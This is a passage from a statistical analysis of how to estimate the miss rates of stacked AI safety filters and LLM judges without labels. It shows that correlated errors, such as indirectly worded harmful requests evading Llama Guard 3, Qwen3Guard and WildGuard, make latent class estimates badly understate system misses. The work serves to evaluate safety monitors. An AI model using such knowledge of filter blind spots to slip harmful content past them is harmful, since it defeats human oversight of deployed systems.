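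With three filters, there are exactly as many proportions as unknowns, so none are left over to test the independence assumption. This is why Pepe and Janes caution strongly against using the method with only three tests. Impossible answers from the formulas, such as a sensitivity above 100% or the square root of a negative number, can still reveal a failure of that assumption. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, solves the same three-classifier problem and uses impossible answers to detect correlated errors. But correlated classifiers can also produce plausible answers, so this check can miss them.

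Four filters give 15 proportions, six more than the independence model has unknowns, so an analyst can check how well the model fits. Walter and Irwig warn that this check may miss real dependence and that a poor fit can have other causes. Adding every pairwise covariance raises the number of unknowns to 21, more than the 15 proportions, so the model needs further restrictions. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption and accepts a range of answers instead of a single one.

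These counts assume that every filter scores every item. In a blocking chain that stops at the first flag, three filters produce only four outcomes: a flag from the first, second or third filter, or a pass from all of them. That gives three free proportions for seven unknowns. Walter and Irwig show that each new test in such a sequence adds two unknowns but only one proportion, so a longer chain makes the shortage worse. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a "rule of three", that every participant needs at least three test results. Shadow running meets this requirement for filters.

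### Why matching counts are not enough

Leo Goodman showed in 1974 that a model can fail to be identifiable even if the data supply at least as many free proportions as it has unknowns. Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) report in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* that people commonly believe otherwise. One of Goodman's examples has four yes-or-no tests and three hidden classes, which gives 14 unknowns and 15 free proportions. But the patterns this model can produce vary in only 13 independent ways, so infinitely many sets of parameters fit equally well. A safety team could easily end up with the same model, for example by using four filters and dividing the traffic into harmless items, easy harmful items and hard harmful items.

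Even the two-class model has exceptions. One of them, *label switching*, affects every latent class model, because the harmful class isn't specified in the equations. Exchanging the two classes turns the prevalence π into 1 − π, each filter's sensitivity into one minus its specificity, and its specificity into one minus its sensitivity, but leaves the predicted frequencies unchanged. Label switching produced the second prevalence in the three-filter example, 80%, for which every filter has a sensitivity of 10% and the specificities are 10%, 20% and 30%.

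An analyst can usually reject this mirror solution by requiring D to be positive, or by knowing that most traffic is harmless. The analyst can also choose the solution that agrees better with the majority vote, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) does for language-model judges.

Requiring every error rate to be below one half is too strict. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a small language model that accepted about 79% of wrong answers but still had a positive D, 0.09, because it accepted correct answers even more often. Similarly, a filter that misses 60% of harmful items is still informative if it rarely raises false alarms.

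Label switching can be a bigger problem in Bayesian software, which averages many plausible parameter values. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* explains that the classes can change meaning during the calculation. If the software drew half its values from near each solution in the example, it would report an average prevalence of 50% and a sensitivity of 50% for filter 1, although neither solution contains those values.

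A filter no better than chance causes a different failure. If filter 3 has a D of zero, both of its covariances with the other filters are zero, and so is the three-way moment. V becomes zero divided by zero, and the analyst is left with two filters and five unknowns. Hui and Walter's design also fails if both groups have the same share of harmful items, because each filter then flags both groups at the same rate and the second group adds no information. An analyst therefore can't create the two populations by splitting the traffic at random.

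Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, proved that such exceptions are rare if the filters are conditionally independent given the hidden class, the number of classes is known, and there are enough filters. Under these conditions the model has *generic identifiability*, which means that the verdicts determine all the parameters, apart from the names of the classes, except at special combinations of values. Parameters chosen at random have zero probability of hitting one of these combinations, just as a random point in a square has zero probability of lying on a given line.

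With two classes, three filters are enough for a unique answer, but only if all three are informative. With three or four classes, five filters are enough. A fifth filter would therefore give the model with harmless, easy and hard items a unique answer, which four filters can't, provided the errors are independent within each class.

The theorem applies to unlimited data. With limited data, a case close to an exception can be almost as bad as the exception itself. A filter with a D of 0.01 satisfies the theorem's conditions, but its covariances with the other filters may be too small to distinguish from chance. A prevalence near zero has much the same effect, because every covariance contains the factor π(1 − π).

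### Why rare harm weakens the estimate

Suppose 100 of 100,000 items are harmful, and three independent filters each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The expected counts are:

| Number of flags | Harmful items | Harmless items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 72.9 | 0.1 |
| Two | 24.3 | 29.7 |
| One | 2.7 | 2,937.4 |
| None | 0.1 | 96,932.9 |

The seven unknowns are identifiable, but nearly all the information about misses comes from the 54 items that exactly two filters flagged and the third passed. More than half of these are harmless items that two filters flagged by mistake. Each filter's true miss rate is 10%, and its estimate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Roughly 40 labelled harmful items would give the same precision as the 100,000 unlabelled items. The estimated system miss rate is the product of the three filters' estimates, and its standard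 error would be more than 80% of the rate itself.

The precision of these estimates depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 95% instead of 99%, about 712 harmless items would have exactly two flags, while the number of harmful ones would stay at 24. The standard error of each miss rate would then be about 17 percentage points, too large to measure a rate of 10%.

The same weakness appears in real data. Walter and Irwig analysed the verdicts of three radiologists who read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining. The estimated prevalence was 5.4%, or about 92 men. The radiologists' estimated false-alarm rates had standard errors of half a percentage point or less, because so many of the men were healthy. The estimated miss rates were 24%, 36% and 25%, with standard errors of 11, 17 and 12 percentage points. A test on just 14 men known to have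 the condition would have estimated the first radiologist's miss rate about as precisely.

The rarer class can also be the innocent one. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes an analysis of 411 American trials for burglary and car theft, which treated the judge and jury as the two tests and the two crimes as the two populations. The estimated rate at which judges would convict innocent defendants was 0%, with a standard error of 40 percentage points, probably because few defendants were innocent.

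Using two populations of AI traffic would also be difficult if harm were rare in both. Suppose the prevalence of harm is 0.1% in one and 0.3% in the other. A filter with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1.09% of the first and 1.27% of the second. If prevalence were equal, a drop in specificity from 99% in the first population to 98.8% in the second would produce about the same difference. The assumption that the filter is equally accurate in both populations would therefore have to hold to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

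More traffic reduces the random error. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* (Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick, 2018) simulated trials of tests for a rare cattle disease, with up to 100,000 animals, and found that useful precision required very large samples. A big AI service could collect that many verdicts in a day. But rare harm also makes the estimate more sensitive to the independence assumption, and more traffic doesn't reduce that sensitivity. In the earlier cascade example, a φ of 0.4 between two filters' false alarms would raise the number of harmless items that both flag from about 10 to 406, four times the number of harmful items in the traffic. A model that rules out correlated false alarms can fit that much agreement only by counting many of those items as harmful.

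## How wrong are latent class estimates when their assumptions fail?

When filters tend to miss the same harmful items, a latent class model usually overestimates each filter's accuracy and can underestimate the system miss rate by a factor of a hundred. Correlated false alarms can bias the estimates in the opposite direction. In both cases the model may match the observed verdicts perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show that the estimates are right.

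### Fitting the model to the running example

In the running example, three filters that raise no false alarms score 1,000,000 items, including 8,000 easy harmful ones and 2,000 hard ones. Each filter flags 9,000 items, each pair has 8,356 flags in common, and all three flag 7,920. Because the filters are alike, these three numbers determine how often every pattern of verdicts occurs, and the formulas for three filters give the model's estimates directly:

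cov = 0.008356 − 0.009² = 0.008275

T = 0.00792 − 3 × 0.009 × 0.008356 + 2 × 0.009³ = 0.007696

V = T ÷ (cov × √cov) = 10.22

π = ½ − √(¼ − 1 ÷ (4 + V²)) = 0.0093

D = √cov ÷ √(π(1 − π)) = 0.9476

The false-alarm rate is 0.009 − πD, or about 0.02%, and adding D gives the sensitivity. The model therefore puts the prevalence at 0.93% instead of 1%, and each filter's sensitivity at 94.8% instead of 90%. With these values it reproduces the observed counts exactly, but it divides them wrongly between harmful and harmless:

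| Number of flags | Items | Truly harmful | Harmful in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 7,920 | 7,920 | 7,920 |
| Two | 1,309 | 1,309 | 1,309 |
| One | 623 | 623 | 72 |
| None | 990,148 | 148 | 1.3 |

The main mistake is in the third row, where the model counts 551 of the 623 items with a single flag as harmless. All 623 are harmful, and nearly all of them are hard. The model miscounts them because, if every filter caught 95% of harmful items independently, two of the three would very rarely miss the same one, and a single flag would more likely be a false alarm.

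When harm and false alarms are both rare, the model's estimate of a filter's sensitivity is very close to the share that filter flags of the items both other filters flagged. Here that share is 7,920 out of 8,356, or 94.8%. Hard items make up 20% of the harmful traffic but only 8% of those 8,356 items, so each filter's estimate is in effect based on an easy sample. Capture-recapture uses the items that one other filter flagged, and it gave a less inflated estimate of 92.8%.

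For a blocking chain, the model multiplies the three estimated miss rates of 5.2% and gets a system miss rate of 0.014%. The true rate is 1.48%, about a hundred times higher. Two separate errors combine to produce this gap:

- The miss rate of each filter is too low, at 5.2% instead of 10%. Across three filters this makes the product about 7 times too small.
- Multiplying is itself wrong. Even the true miss rates multiply to only 0.1%, which is about 15 times too small.

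An analyst who somehow learned each filter's true miss rate would therefore remove only the smaller of the two errors.

The model can also rank filters wrongly. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of harmful items, the first two have a miss correlation φ of 0.4, and the third misses items independently of both. If 1% of items are harmful and there are no false alarms, the model estimates miss rates of 6%, 6% and 10%. A team that removed the filter with the highest estimated miss rate to save money would remove the third, leaving a system miss rate of 4.6%. Removing either of the others would leave 1%. The same error could affect a service that runs two language-model judges alongside a set of text rules.

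### Why the estimates are usually too favourable

John Uebersax published a general explanation in 1988, and Spencer extended it in the working paper that also covers the burglary and car theft trials, later published as *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Diagnostic and Other Classifiers* (2012). It starts from the fact that the model's two classes are not necessarily the harmful and the harmless items. They are whatever two groups best account for the verdicts. The result is that a filter's true miss rate and false-alarm rate are at least as high as the rates in the model's classes if two conditions hold:

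- The filter flags items in the model's "harmful" class at least as often as items in its "harmless" class.
- Once we know which of the model's classes an item belongs to, knowing whether it is truly harmful tells us nothing more about the verdicts.

To see why, suppose a filter misses 5% of the model's harmful class and passes 99% of its harmless class. If the two classes were perfectly accurate, the true miss rate would be 5%. If instead a tenth of the truly harmful items are in the model's harmless class, the true miss rate is the weighted average 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 99%, or 14.4%. Under the first condition, the filter passes at least as large a share of the harmless class as of the harmful class, so misplaced items can raise the true miss rate but not lower it. The second condition lets us use the class averages for the misplaced items. The same argument works for false alarms.

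An analyst can check the first condition using the model's estimates. The second condition involves the unknown truth, so unlabelled data cannot confirm it. The second condition holds if all the items in a class have the same chance of producing each pattern of verdicts. Spencer shows that it can also hold when items vary in difficulty, provided the variation is unrelated to both the model's classes and the truth.

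Spencer divides the total error into sampling error, error from a wrongly specified model, and what psychologists call invalidity, the difference between the latent class and the true one. The result gives the direction of the invalidity alone. Wrongly assuming that filters err independently misspecifies the model, and no such rule applies to that error. The result also applies only to rates, not to numbers of misses. If the model overestimates the prevalence of harmful items, it may overestimate how many a filter missed even though its estimate of the miss rate is too low.

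The running example breaks the second condition. Among the items that the model treats as harmless, 551 harmful ones got a flag and no truly harmless ones did. The model still overstates sensitivity, but it slightly understates specificity, at 99.98% when the true value is 100%.

### When the bias goes the other way

Correlated false alarms can reverse the error in the sensitivity estimate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 items are harmful and each of three filters catches 90% of them, with independent misses. Each filter also raises about 1,000 false alarms, a rate of 1%. If the false alarms were independent too, the model would be correct. Suppose instead that they all come from 2,500 harmless items that look alarming, such as crime fiction, and that each filter flags 40% of these. The correlation (φ) between two filters' false alarms is then 0.39.

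| | Truth | Latent class estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| Sensitivity of each filter | 90% | 48% |
| Specificity of each filter | 99% | 99.9% |
| System miss rate | 0.1% | 13.7% |

The estimated system miss rate is now more than a hundred times too *high*. The alarming items far outnumber the harmful ones, so the model's "harmful" class is mostly crime fiction, and the estimated sensitivity mostly measures how often the filters flag it. If the filters flagged crime fiction more reliably than they flag real harm, the estimated sensitivity would be too high again.

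Real filters may well have both problems, and then the errors in estimated sensitivity can cancel. If we add 5,000 alarming but harmless items to the running example, and each filter again flags 40% of them, the estimated sensitivity is 90.0%, which happens to be correct. The estimated system miss rate is 0.1%, a fifteenth of the true rate, because the model still multiplies the filters' miss rates as if they were independent. Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014) warn in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* that ignoring positive correlation among both sick and healthy patients can make estimates of sensitivity and specificity either too high or too low.

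Spencer gives a more extreme counterexample, in which every test reports one feature of the case and the latent class doesn't capture how that feature is related to the truth. The model can then estimate a false-alarm rate near 100% when the true rate is 50%. The example is contrived, but a set of filters that all react to the same keyword would be fairly similar.

### Checks against known answers

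Spencer collects two studies in which researchers fitted the three-test model and compared its estimates with the truth. In the first, 666 people took three tests for hearing impairment, and a more reliable test showed who was impaired. In the second, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three questions about whether they had ever received a D or an F, and the university's records showed who had. A miss is an impaired person who passes a hearing test, or a graduate with a D or an F who denies having received one.

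| | True miss rate | Latent class estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearing test 1 | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Hearing test 2 | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| Hearing test 3 | 24.9% | 10.2% |
| "Did you ever receive a 'D' or 'F'?" | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| "... an unsatisfactory or failing grade?" | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| "What was the worst grade you ever received?" | 25.0% | 1.2% |

All six estimates are too low, some by a factor of more than ten. The hearing tests' true false-alarm rates were between 36% and 54%, but they were estimated at between 13% and 31%.

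Pepe and Janes print the full hearing data, which also give the combined miss rate. Of the 277 people with impaired hearing, 38 passed all three tests, so a doctor who followed up anyone with at least one positive result would miss 13.7%. Multiplying the model's miss rates for the three tests gives 0.39%, about a thirty-fifth of that. The larger error is in the model's separate rates, which make the product about eight times too small. Multiplying them as if the tests' errors were independent accounts for a further factor of more than four.

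The model's probabilities for individual people are also far too extreme. It estimates a 99% chance of impairment for people with three positive results and under 1% for people with three negative results, when 63% and 23% of them were actually impaired. Its estimates suggest diagnosing anyone with at least two positive results, but that rule would have missed 30% of the impaired people and wrongly diagnosed 42% of the others.

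Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008), in *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, ran the survey of graduates to test whether the method could identify a badly written question. They deliberately made the second of the three questions vague, and the model correctly identified it as the worst. It also estimated that 55% of the graduates had received a bad grade, which was closer to the true 60% than the answers to any single question (25% to 46%). But it made the other two questions look almost perfect, probably because someone who hides a bad grade once will hide it again a few minutes later. A graduate who denies a bad grade three times looks just like one who never had one, in the same way that a well-disguised request that gets past every filter looks like a harmless one.

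Latent class estimates erred in the same direction on language models as on the hearing and survey data. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched the correct answers. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, and human labels served as the truth. On the easier of two question sets, ten verdicts from one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A latent class model that treated them as ten independent verdicts underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from the human labels. Repeated verdicts from one model are an extreme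 case of correlation, so estimates for separate filters should be less wrong.

The method can still be useful. Hui and Walter's estimates for their tuberculosis tests came close to the results for confirmed patients. A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence led to bias and unreliable intervals, but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. That advantage depends on the case. In the running example, treating filter A as the truth would put filter B's sensitivity at 92.8%, closer to the real 90% than the latent class estimate, because filter A raises no false alarms.

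### Filters that are less accurate on some traffic

Hui and Walter's design, which needs only two filters, also assumes that each filter is equally accurate in both populations. In *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), Toft, Jørgensen and Højsgaard simulated a test whose sensitivity differed between the two populations. The estimated sensitivity moved towards the value in the population with more disease, because that population supplies most of the data on sick individuals.

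The error can be worse if the two populations have similar shares of harmful items. Suppose attackers in suspicious accounts disguise their requests better, so filter 1 catches 80% of harmful items from suspicious accounts and 90% from new accounts, while filter 2 catches 70% and 80%, respectively. Both filters raise false alarms on 10% of harmless items in both groups, their errors are independent, and 10% of the items from new accounts are harmful. If 70% of the items from suspicious accounts are harmful, the method estimates filter 1's sensitivity at 79%, close to its true value in that group, as Toft and colleagues would predict. But if only 20% are harmful, the estimate is 69%, lower than the true value in either group.

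When the filters are less sensitive in the more harmful population, the difference in flag rates between the two populations shrinks, which makes the filters look worse in both. If the attackers in suspicious accounts were cruder instead, and the sensitivities were swapped, the estimate for filter 1 would be 96%, higher than its true sensitivity in either population. An analyst can't tell even the direction of the bias without knowing which population contains the attacks that are harder to detect.

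Kreuter and colleagues tested the two-population design on their survey, using two questions at a time and dividing the graduates in different ways. Dividing them by gender roughly satisfied both assumptions about the populations, since more men than women had received a bad grade and both sexes hid it about equally often on most questions. Even so, the estimated miss rates for the first and third questions were 1.7% and 3.4%, when the true rates were both about 25%, because each person's answers were still correlated.

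Dividing the graduates by how they took the survey (with an interviewer, by telephone keypad or online) broke both assumptions. The share with bad grades was about the same in each group, but graduates answered more honestly online. When Kreuter and colleagues paired the first question with the vague one, they estimated the vague question's miss rate at 0%, when it was actually 59%. They also split the graduates at random, which in theory gives the method no information about the error rates. The software still produced plausible estimates, but these varied from one random split to the next, so the researchers averaged the results of three splits.

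### More than two kinds of item

The two-class model assumes that all harmful items are alike and all harmless items are alike. In the running example, the hard items break the first assumption and the crime fiction breaks the second. Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, using rapid tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial disease, in Tanzania. They found that fitting two classes when there were more could seriously bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, even when the departure from two classes was too small for the usual checks of fit to detect routinely.

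With safety filters, the extra kinds of item may come from how people phrase requests. Karne wrote each of the 647 harmful requests in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones. Qwen3Guard flagged 40% and 99%, and WildGuard flagged 54% and 99%. If traffic mixes wordings, a latent class model may separate blunt requests from the rest instead of harmful requests from harmless ones.

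We can use those flag rates to estimate the effect. Suppose 1% of a service's requests are harmful, half of them blunt and half indirect. Suppose also that each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and that the filters' errors are independent once the wording is known.

| | True sensitivity | Latent class estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.5% | 80% |
| Qwen3Guard | 69.5% | 95% |
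| WildGuard | 76.5% | 96% |

The latent class model counts about 99% of the blunt requests as harmful but only about a quarter of the indirect ones. It estimates the system miss rate of a blocking chain at 0.04%, when the true rate is 11.7%, about 300 times higher. Almost all the misses are indirect requests, which the protected model was also most likely to answer in Karne's tests. The size of the error depends on the mixture of blunt and indirect requests, which is invented here, and the problem would disappear if every request were blunt.

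Harmless items can vary in the same way. *GLiGuard* (2026) examines a sample of errors made by the small safety classifier it introduces, and reports that the classifier often reacted to words such as "punish" or "burn it down" in innocent contexts. If several filters do this, their "harmful" class will include some harmless requests with alarming vocabulary.

The developers also thought that many apparent errors were mistakes or debatable choices in the reference labels. Latent class models don't avoid this difficulty, because somebody still has to decide what the estimated class means. Pepe and Janes object that the method estimates how accurately a test detects a disease that nobody has defined. Spencer gives the example of a defendant who committed the crime but against whom the evidence is weak. Whether a guilty verdict is an error depends on whether the standard is factual guilt or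 legal proof. Likewise, the class a model infers from filter verdicts may not match a company's policy on what is unsafe.

### Why a good fit is not reassuring

With only three filters, you can't detect correlated errors from how well the model fits the data. The model matched the running example exactly, even though it was badly wrong. Pepe and Janes found overwhelming evidence that the hearing tests' errors were correlated, but they could do so only because they knew who was actually impaired. In the published version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they conclude that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when the independence assumption is false.

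A fourth filter makes it possible to test the model's fit, but the test may not be sensitive enough. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) simulated data based on three medical studies in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*. They found that, with the usual numbers of patients, tests of fit often failed to detect correlations large enough to matter.

Large AI services can more easily detect that the independence assumption fails because they have more data. If we add a fourth filter of the same kind to the running example, the best-fitting independence model predicts that about 256 of the million items will have exactly two flags. The actual number is about 731, far too many to be chance. In a sample of 10,000 items, the two numbers would be about 3 and 7, which is much weaker evidence.

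Rejecting the independence model doesn't show which model should replace it. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, compared models that allow tests' errors to be correlated in different ways. Some such models let difficulty vary smoothly across patients, while others divide patients into a few levels of difficulty. Albert and Dodd showed that choosing the wrong form of correlation can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests the data may not be enough to tell which form is right. Pepe and Janes report that, in this work, models fitted to the same data gave widely different estimates of accuracy. A summary from the NIH, the US medical research agency, calls it "generally nearly impossible" to distinguish between the competing models.

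The running example shows how far apart such models can be. Each of these three explanations reproduces the verdicts of its three filters exactly:

| Explanation | Harmful items | Miss rate of each filter | System miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All harmful items are alike, and there are a few false alarms | 9,302 | 5.2% | 0.014% |
| Some harmful items are easy and some hard, with no false alarms | 10,000 | 10% | 1.48% |
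| The same, plus 5,000 harmful items that no filter can recognise | 15,000 | 40% | 34% |

Verdicts from a fourth filter would rule out the first explanation, but they couldn't separate the second from the third if the new filter also failed to recognise the extra 5,000 items, because no filter would ever flag those items. More traffic wouldn't help either.

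## Can modelling the correlation correct the estimate?

A latent class model that allows for correlated errors can recover the true miss rates if the analyst specifies the correlation correctly and has enough data. The analyst can rarely tell from the filters' verdicts which specification is correct, and so must rely on knowledge of which filters share errors, an assumed distribution of difficulty, or prior beliefs about the error rates. If these are wrong, the new estimate can be as misleading as the old one.

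### Covariance terms

The simplest correction allows for correlated errors between chosen pairs of filters. Vacek proposed it in 1985, and Dendukuri and Joseph described a Bayesian version in 2001. If filters 1 and 2 are such a pair, the two-filter formula gives the share of harmful items that both miss as m₁m₂ + cov. The share that both flag also rises by cov, and the shares that only filter 1 or only filter 2 misses each fall by cov. A second covariance can account for correlated false alarms in the same way. The model still multiplies the probabilities of the remaining filters' verdicts.

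This model suits cases where only particular pairs of filters share a cause of error, such as two judges built on the same base model. The analyst supplies the missing information by assuming that all other pairs have zero covariance.

That declaration can be enough. In the earlier case, three filters each miss 10%, the first two have a φ of 0.4, and the third is independent of both. Of 10,000 harmful items, the first two catch 9,540 between them. The third catches 8,586 of those and misses 954, and it catches another 414 that the first two both missed. An analyst who knows that the third is independent can treat the first two as a single source and use capture-recapture. The estimate of what all three missed is 954 × 414 ÷ 8,586, or 46 items, which is correct.

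The same restriction fails in the running example, where the same items are hard for all three filters. Treating two of the filters as a single source gives an estimate of about 20 missed items. That is better than the estimate of about 7 from a model with no correlation, but the true number is 148.

### A difficulty score for each item

Qu, Tan and Kutner's 1996 model suits errors with a general cause. It gives every harmful item a hidden score z for how easy it is to catch:

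probability that filter j flags the item = Φ(aⱼ + bⱼz)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The parameter aⱼ sets how often filter j flags harmful items in general, and bⱼ sets how strongly it responds to the item's score. If every b is zero, the filters err independently. Otherwise, they err independently only among items with the same score, and the system miss rate of a blocking chain is the probability that every filter misses, averaged over all scores. Harmless items can have a score of their own.

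This model takes Eckhardt and Lee's account of correlated failure and adds the assumption that the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The items that at least one filter caught determine the a and b values, and the assumed distribution then implies how many harder items every filter missed.

A single score can't describe every pattern of correlation. Suppose two judges share one blind spot, two keyword filters share another, and the pairs have nothing in common. The model can correlate the judges only if both have a b above zero, and the same is true of the keyword filters. But then it also correlates each judge with each keyword filter.

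### Log-linear and probit models

A log-linear model gives each pattern of verdicts a weight, separately for harmful and harmless items:

log of weight = sum of λⱼ over filters that flag + sum of λⱼₖ over pairs that both flag

A pattern's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all patterns. The pair term λⱼₖ is the log odds ratio between filters j and k when the other filters' verdicts are held fixed. Leaving out terms for groups of three or more filters assumes, as three-filter capture-recapture does, that a third filter's verdict doesn't change this odds ratio.

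Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that the log-linear weights always produce valid probabilities, whereas covariance terms need limits that become complicated with more than two tests. On one simulated data set of 2,000 people, their log-linear model took 1.3 seconds to fit and the difficulty-score model took 51 minutes.

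A probit model gives each filter a hidden number for every item, and the filter flags the item if that number is above zero. Within each class, the numbers follow a joint normal distribution with a separate correlation for every pair of filters. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, stress that the difficulty-score model is a restricted version of this one, in which the correlation between filters j and k must equal:

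bⱼbₖ ÷ √((1 + bⱼ²)(1 + bₖ²))

The full probit model can therefore describe the two judges and two keyword filters, but it requires estimating more quantities. Five filters have ten correlations in each class, compared with five b values.

### One set of counts, four estimates

The choice between these models can matter more than the amount of data. In the running example, all three filters flag 7,920 items, exactly two flag 1,309 and exactly one flags 623. Suppose the analyst knows that none of these are false alarms and that the three filters are alike. Each of the following assumptions then reproduces the three counts exactly:

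| Assumption about the harmful items | Missed by all three | System miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some are easy and some hard, and each filter misses 2% of the easy ones | 148 | 1.5% |
| The chance of a miss follows a beta distribution | 303 | 3.0% |
| The difficulty score follows a normal distribution | 372 | 3.6% |
| Log-linear model with pair terms only | 855 | 8.0% |

The first row gives the true value. The beta distribution in the second row is a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The full probit model would give the same answer as the third row, because the two models coincide with three identical filters. All four estimates are far above the 0.014% from the independence model, so allowing for correlation moves the estimates in the right direction. But the highest is more than five times the lowest, and more traffic of the same kind wouldn't narrow the gap.

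### When the prior decides the answer

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior distribution. If the data contain no information about some quantity, the posterior for that quantity is the same as the prior. The software still prints an interval, and its appearance doesn't show whether it came from the data or the prior.

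The two-filter version of the running example makes this easy to see. With no false alarms, the number of items that both filters miss is the capture-recapture estimate of 50 multiplied by the odds ratio between their verdicts on harmful items. The counts say nothing about that odds ratio. If the analyst's beliefs about it don't depend on the counts, the 95% interval for the misses comes straight from the prior:

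| 95% prior range for the odds ratio | Items missed by both | System miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 to 2.7 | 19 to 132 | 0.2% to 1.4% |
| 0.14 to 7.1 | 7 to 352 | 0.1% to 3.5% |
| 2.8 to 20 | 138 to 977 | 1.4% to 9.2% |

The true values are 356 items and 3.56%. The first two priors centre on independence, and both intervals miss the true values, the second only just. The second prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the log odds ratio, which Okkaoglu and colleagues used as a vague default for their pair terms. Only the third prior, from an analyst who expected a positive correlation, gives an interval that contains the true values. The first interval is the narrowest because the first analyst was the most confident, and it would be about as wide even with a billion items of traffic.

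With more filters, the data do contain some information about correlation, and it becomes harder to tell how much the prior contributes. Some priors also involve stronger assumptions than their users realise. Cerullo and colleagues explain that the usual prior for the correlations in a probit model pulls each one closer to zero as the number of tests (here, filters) grows. At its flattest setting, each correlation has a standard deviation of 0.5 with three filters but 0.3 with ten. A team that adds filters without changing the setting is therefore assuming more strongly that any two of them are nearly independent.

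### When the right model helps and the wrong one hurts

Statisticians have tested these models on simulated patients, whose true condition they know. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* simulated 500 people, half of them infected, who each took five tests. In one set of simulations, among infected people, the results of four tests depended on the same hidden trait, and the fifth erred independently. Over 1,000 data sets, the 95% intervals for the sensitivities of the four related tests contained the true values 95.5% of the time under the correct model and 80.4% of the time under the model that assumed independent errors.

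The independence model did far worse on the fifth test, which was not correlated with the others. Its intervals for that test's specificity contained the true value only 8.3% of the time, against 96.9% for the correct model. The likely reason is that the model treats agreement among the four related tests as evidence of infection, so when only the fifth test detects an infection, the model tends to count it as a false alarm. The model could similarly overestimate the false-alarm rate of a layer of text rules that catches what several judges miss.

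Modelling the correlation in the wrong class was no better than leaving it out. A model that allowed correlated errors only among uninfected people had a success rate of 8.4% for the fifth test's specificity. Allowing for correlation among infected people when there was none reduced precision by at most 2%, so the study recommends including it even when its presence is doubtful. The most general model, with correlation in both classes, was harder to fit, and 3% to 13% of its runs failed the convergence checks.

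On real data, nobody knows which class to choose. The same study reanalysed results from five tests on 320 Thai patients with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The culture test's estimated miss rate was 40% assuming the other four tests' errors were correlated only among infected patients, 26% assuming they were correlated only among uninfected patients, and 33% assuming they were correlated in both groups.

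Okkaoglu and colleagues' 2026 study asked what happens when the analyst knows which pairs are correlated but may have the wrong kind of model. They generated data from covariance, difficulty-score and log-linear models, using values based on studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis (a parasitic disease) and childhood tuberculosis, plus a hypothetical fourth case. They then fitted log-linear models with the right pairs to 1,250 data sets in each of 36 scenarios. With 2,000 people per data set, the results varied a good deal:

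- For leishmaniasis, the estimates were right on average when the data came from a covariance or log-linear model. When they came from a difficulty-score model, the estimated sensitivities were 3 to 7 percentage points too high.
- For tuberculosis, even the model that had generated the data overestimated two tests' sensitivities by about 7 points. Data from the other two kinds of model raised the error to between 9 and 13 points.
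- For HIV, the independence model fitted the data badly, yet its estimates were unbiased.

The tuberculosis errors shrank when the sample was increased to 5,000 people, so they were at least partly due to too little data. In the hypothetical case, where errors were correlated in both classes, the bias on data from the covariance model grew with the larger sample. This suggests that the log-linear model was the wrong kind of model for those data.

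Cerullo and colleagues compared the probit model with the difficulty-score model on five simulated tests. The difficulty-score model did acceptably on data it could have generated. It failed when the correlations among diseased people varied more, from 0.10 to 0.65, and sometimes did worse than assuming independence. The probit model did best overall. Getting the correlations right mattered less when the tests were very sensitive, because there were few misses to correlate.

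The probit model benefited somewhat from its priors in this comparison. The researchers gave both models fairly informative priors for the first test, centred on or near its true accuracy. A filter team would need comparable outside knowledge of at least one filter.

These results seem unlikely to carry over to AI traffic. All the simulations had a prevalence of at least 20%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 5,000 items would contain about five harmful ones, too few to estimate any correlation between misses. The studies were also designed to estimate each test's accuracy and the prevalence, rather than the share of cases that every test misses.

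### Can the data show which filters are correlated?

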